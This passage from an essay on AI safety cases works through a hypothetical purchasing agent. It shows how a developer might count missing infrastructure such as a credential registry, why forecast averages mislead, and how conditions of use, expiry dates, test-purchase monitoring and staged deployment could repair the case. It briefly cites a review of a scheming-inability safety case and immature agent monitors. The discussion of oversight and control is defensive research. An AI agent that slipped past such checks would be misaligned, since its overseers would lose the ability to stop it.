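The more unbuilt pieces of infrastructure a safety case needs, the less likely it is that all of them will be ready. If a case needs four pieces, each with an 80% chance of being ready, and those chances are independent, the chance that all four are ready is 41% ($0.8^4$). If the chances aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The lower figure comes from the "sum of doubts" method, which Barrett and colleagues applied in their 2025 paper on confidence. It subtracts the sum of the four 20% doubts from 100%.

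### Removing each one

Without the registry, the agent causes 2 incidents a year, and the claim about the number of incidents fails. Without the card network's refunds, an incident costs the user more, but the claim still holds. The proposed law makes no difference today, so the developer can leave it out of the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, allow a line of argument to end only in evidence, a declared assumption, a separate argument (which may still need developing), or a doubt that the author has accepted because they are confident it won't change the decision. The registry's absence can't be an accepted doubt, because it turns a pass into a fail. The author can't declare the registry as an assumption either, because the assumption would be false. The author should instead mark this part of the argument as unfinished.

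Uncertainty about the registry also leaves the claim without support. In the method that the 2025 paper applies, if an investigation can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it challenges is "unsupported", and so is every claim above it. The paper also tentatively proposes a new category, "contextual doubt", for outside factors that the developer can't control. The category is useful because more testing of the purchasing agent can't show whether shops will join the registry.

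Removing dependencies one at a time can miss those that back each other up. If the registry and human approval would each be enough to keep the agent within its limit, removing only one makes it look unnecessary. The developer should also remove groups of dependencies that could fail together, such as those with the same funder or supplier.

### Counting only what exists

The agent already carries its own credentials, so a purchase is protected whenever the shop checks them. At today's 20% coverage, the registry cuts incidents by 14% ($0.7 \times 0.2$):

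$$2 \times (1 - 0.14) = 1.72$$

The case still fails. The 20% must be the share of this agent's purchases made at shops that reject bad credentials, not the share of shops that have signed up, which could be much higher. The developer also needs evidence for the 70%, for example from a pilot in which some shops check credentials and similar shops don't.

A safety case gets no credit for vague protections under this rule. In the robotics trial, Barrett and colleagues dropped an inherited assumption that oversight designed for people would work as well on AI, partly because no measurement could support or undermine it. The claim that "society will adapt" is untestable for the same reason.

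A developer who is disappointed by 1.72 may be tempted to use a forecast instead. Suppose the trade association will decide just before launch whether to complete the registry or close it, and the developer puts the chance of completion at 40%. The average is then

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.44$$

which is below the limit.

| What the developer counts | Incidents a year | Within the limit of 1.5? |
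|---|---|---|
| Its own controls | 2 | No |
| The registry at today's coverage | 1.72 | No |
| A 40% chance of a complete registry | 1.44 on average | Apparently |
| A complete registry | 0.6 | Yes |

### Why the average misleads

The agent will cause either 0.6 or 2 incidents a year. The expected rate of 1.44 is a weighted average of the two and matches neither outcome. The developer would be launching an agent with a 60% chance of causing 2 incidents a year, which exceeds its limit.

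A registry that covers 36% of purchases today and one that covers none, but has a 36% chance of being complete by launch, both give an average of just under 1.5 incidents a year. The agent is within its limit with the first registry, but with the second it has a 64% chance of causing 2 incidents a year.

The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues separates a claim from the confidence in it, which the average mixes together. A forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 19 times in 20 can say "it will be sunny" with 95% confidence, where the 95% describes the forecasting rather than the weather. Here the claim is "at most 1.5 incidents a year", and the developer's confidence in it is 40%. Few people would approve a launch on those terms. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue more generally, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.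 The developer should at least show the decision-maker both outcomes and their probabilities.

The average also depends heavily on the chance of completion, which nobody can check. The case passes if that chance is above about 36%, so a developer who is keen to launch need only be slightly optimistic. Of the eight dated projects, one in four arrived within a year of its target. If the developer used that rate, the average would be 1.65 and the case would fail.

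Better forecasting methods may not help much with this kind of question. In the 2025 paper, 50 copies of a language model served as a panel of forecasters on 100 selected questions, and their probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. But many of the questions on which the panel and Metaculus differed most were about political or organisational developments, and such developments also decide whether somebody completes a registry.

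Averages are useful when the risks are independent. If an insurer covered 1,000 such agents, each relying on a different registry with an independent 40% chance of completion, it could expect close to 1,440 incidents a year. When agents share infrastructure, their risks nearly always rise or fall together. If all 1,000 relied on the same registry, the insurer should prepare for about 600 incidents if the registry is completed, or about 2,000 if it is not.

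### Conditions of use and the repaired case

The developer can make the hoped-for registry a condition of use. The case needs at least 36% coverage, so the developer might require 45% to allow for measurement error, which would bring incidents down to 1.37 a year. Under this condition, the agent may buy from any shop once at least 45% of its purchases would be at shops that check. Because the condition sets no date, a late registry delays the wider launch without making the case false.

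Somebody has to enforce the condition. In the robotics trial, a policy prohibited using the coding agent on the safety case or the review process. Barrett and colleagues recorded a defeater because this was only a policy, and violations might go unnoticed. The purchasing agent's software should block an order until the shop completes the check. *WAP* (2021) similarly requires conditional safety certificates to be in a form that the system can execute while it runs.

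Until coverage reaches 45%, the developer could use a substitute, such as asking the user to approve every purchase from a shop that doesn't check. If approval prevented 30% of incidents at those shops, the total would be 1.24 a year:

$$2 \times (0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7) = 1.24$$

People may stop reading the requests after a few weeks, but the case would hold as long as approval still prevented about 14% of incidents at those shops.

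A substitute for a missing dependency has to exist too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses proposals for antivirus-like monitors for agents, firewalls that control the data agents send and receive, and oversight shared among several parties. It finds none of them mature enough for confident use in the real world. A developer who replaced the registry with one of these would still have a missing dependency.

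A simpler repair is to let the agent buy only from shops that check identity. If users move all their purchases to those shops, the agent causes 0.6 incidents a year. If they use it only for the fifth of purchases they already make there, it causes 0.12 ($2 \times 0.2 \times 0.3$), assuming that incidents are spread evenly across purchases. Both figures are well within the limit. Even if users move all their purchases, the check needs to prevent only 25% of incidents, so the case could still hold if the claimed 70% is much too high.

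The repaired case makes a smaller claim, and users lose access to most shops. The repair also gives fraudsters a reason to set up shops that only pretend to check, so the developer needs its own list of shops that have passed a test.

Developers already restrict agents in comparable ways. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, 8 of 35 participants described limiting which tools an agent could use or how it could use them. Five reduced what they expected the agent to do to match the model's abilities. Others may have done the same without mentioning it.

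If a developer can't make a safety case for any useful deployment, it can change the decision it is trying to justify. The robotics team first narrowed its plan from general use across the company to use by product developers. It still couldn't make the case, so it asked whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence. That decision needs much less assurance, because nobody is relying on the agent yet.

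### Expiry dates and monitors

The robotics team's main claim covers three months and a stated model version, surrounding software and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't add it to the product until the company has repeated the tests. The purchasing agent's case could also expire after three months, or sooner if the model changes or coverage falls.

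Developers should also say in advance what would make the case invalid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this because developers are improving some of the abilities that the case says the model lacks. The purchasing agent's case, for example, would become invalid if a shop on the approved list accepted a cancelled credential.

Counting incidents would reveal a problem too slowly. If incidents happen independently, an agent that causes 2 a year has a 61% chance of causing none in a given three months, and one that causes 0.6 a year has an 86% chance. Three months without an incident is therefore weak evidence that the check works. Test purchases would reveal a problem much faster. If a tenth of the approved shops had stopped checking, 50 test purchases with cancelled credentials at randomly chosen shops would have a 99% chance of revealing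 it.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires measurements of this sort, called safety performance indicators. They compare what the designers assumed about the world with what operators observe. But *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) notes that safety cases lacked an explicit argument for how these indicators keep a case valid. The developer should therefore show that somebody will read the results and can stop the agent in time.

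### Would this block useful systems?

If developers can't count future protections, people may have to wait for systems that would help them, and that delay can also do harm. A shopping agent is a convenience for most people, but it could matter much more to someone who can't easily use a website. The missing infrastructure might also be almost certain to arrive, with contracts signed and equipment on its way.

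In that last case, the rule puts very little burden on the developer, which can finish its safety case now and launch on the day somebody confirms that the infrastructure works. If the infrastructure turns out not to work, waiting will have prevented a launch that relied on it.

When the dependency is less certain to arrive, the developer can still ask for a higher limit, for example by arguing that the agent's benefits may justify 2 serious incidents a year. The insurer, and ideally the people exposed to the risk, can consider that argument openly. If the developer instead kept the limit at 1.5 and lowered the estimate to 1.44 based on a forecast, it would hide the choice from them.

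Still, some systems have no useful narrow version. A developer can't restrict a model to approved shops after publishing its weights, so a missing dependency may block the release altogether. This is a drawback of the procedure, but it seems the right result when the harm would be severe.

### Does infrastructure need deployment first?

Shops have little reason to check agents' credentials until agents start buying from them, so developers and shops could each wait for the other, as happened with V2V.

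Staged deployment can provide evidence that would take too long to gather beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this for airliners, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing that directly would take around 115,000 years, but on the first day the maker only needs assurance for the first few months and the first few aircraft. If engineers begin with 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults, a period without failures can justify expecting about ten times as long without a critical failure, so each stage of flying supports the next.

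A new airliner still has to be safe enough on its first passenger flight. Later flights give engineers more confidence in it, but they don't make up for a missing part. Staged deployment therefore answers the objection only if the first stage meets its limit without the missing infrastructure, the developer can stop or reverse that stage, and each expansion depends on measured coverage.

The first stage should also create demand for the protection. If the purchasing agent buys only from shops that check credentials, each shop that installs the check gains customers, which it wouldn't if the agent bought from every shop. The narrow launch could therefore build the registry faster than an open one, provided the agent is popular enough for shops to want its business.

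Staging works badly when the protection is nearly useless at low coverage, as V2V warnings are. It also fails when a small launch can do enormous damage. Limiting access to 100 people doesn't make a model safe if it could help one person make a biological weapon, unless the developer has good reason to trust all 100.

### Should a developer fund what it relies on?

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) argues that companies deploying AI agents make society more vulnerable, even if they don't train the models. It proposes indicators of what these companies contribute to resilience in return, and tries them out on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show that a company has contributed, but they are weaker evidence of how much risk the contribution removed.

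A developer that profits from an agent and relies on a registry to make it safe has a good reason to help pay for the registry. Doing so may also benefit the developer commercially, because paying for shops to install the check could raise coverage from 20% to 45% and open the rest of the market. The safety case should give credit only for the resulting coverage, not for the money spent.

If a registry depends on one developer's money, its operator may hesitate to cancel that developer's credentials, and the developer's rivals can benefit without paying. A shared fund with an independent operator would reduce both problems. Some of the money should go to testing, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". A developer that runs the registry itself can no longer treat it as outside infrastructure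 and must supply the evidence that the registry works.

### What if rivals are less careful?

A strict developer may lose customers to a careless one, and the public may end up worse off. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer limits it to shops that check, and a rival's agent causes twice as many incidents per purchase. The strict developer's agent causes 0.12 incidents a year. If all the other purchases move to the rival, they cause another 3.2 ($0.8 \times 4$), for a total of 3.32. The total would have been 1.72 if the strict developer had launched everywhere.

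The restriction reduces total harm only if fewer than half of the displaced purchases go to the rival. This is a real argument for the wider launch, and it resembles Anthropic's argument about developers who pause alone.

A developer that says customers would otherwise use a rival's more dangerous agent is arguing that its launch reduces total incidents, even though its own agent exceeds the agreed limit. It would need evidence about where customers would go and how dangerous the rival's agent is, and it has an interest in exaggerating both. The people who set the limit should decide whether to waive it on those grounds. A rule requiring every agent to use the missing check would remove most of the conflict between enforcing the limit and reducing total incidents, and a published list of missing dependencies would help regulators see which rule to write.

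### Are safety cases the right tool?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases suit AI, because the method was designed mainly to address accidents rather than deliberate attacks. Advocates of safety cases partly agree. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them.

The removal test still works against an intelligent opponent, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate how often the protection fails. The credit rule is more vulnerable, because the registry might prevent 70% of incidents this month but far fewer once fraudsters have studied it. The developer should hire attackers who know how the check works, use their results, and repeat the exercise before each expiry date. Where an attacker can easily choose an uncovered route, partial coverage may deserve no credit.

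Another objection is that companies won't make safety cases to a high standard. External reviewers found that even DeepMind's unusually explicit case left defeaters unresolved. In the robotics trial, a team of four worked for 12 weeks with two people supporting them, and their case still lacked most of the evidence it needed. Feakins and colleagues also discuss alignment researcher Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone assigned to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs of danger.

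Feakins and colleagues reply that the criticism applies to "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve a decision already made. As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggest having one team argue for safety while others, inside and outside the company, try to find flaws. This should reduce unintentional bias, but it can't make a company act on an unwelcome result.

The first three steps of the procedure are useful even to a company that never writes a full safety case. The company could publish the table of dependencies in an ordinary risk report without claiming that the system is safe enough. An insurer or a large customer could ask for the table before signing a contract and check for itself whether the registry exists.
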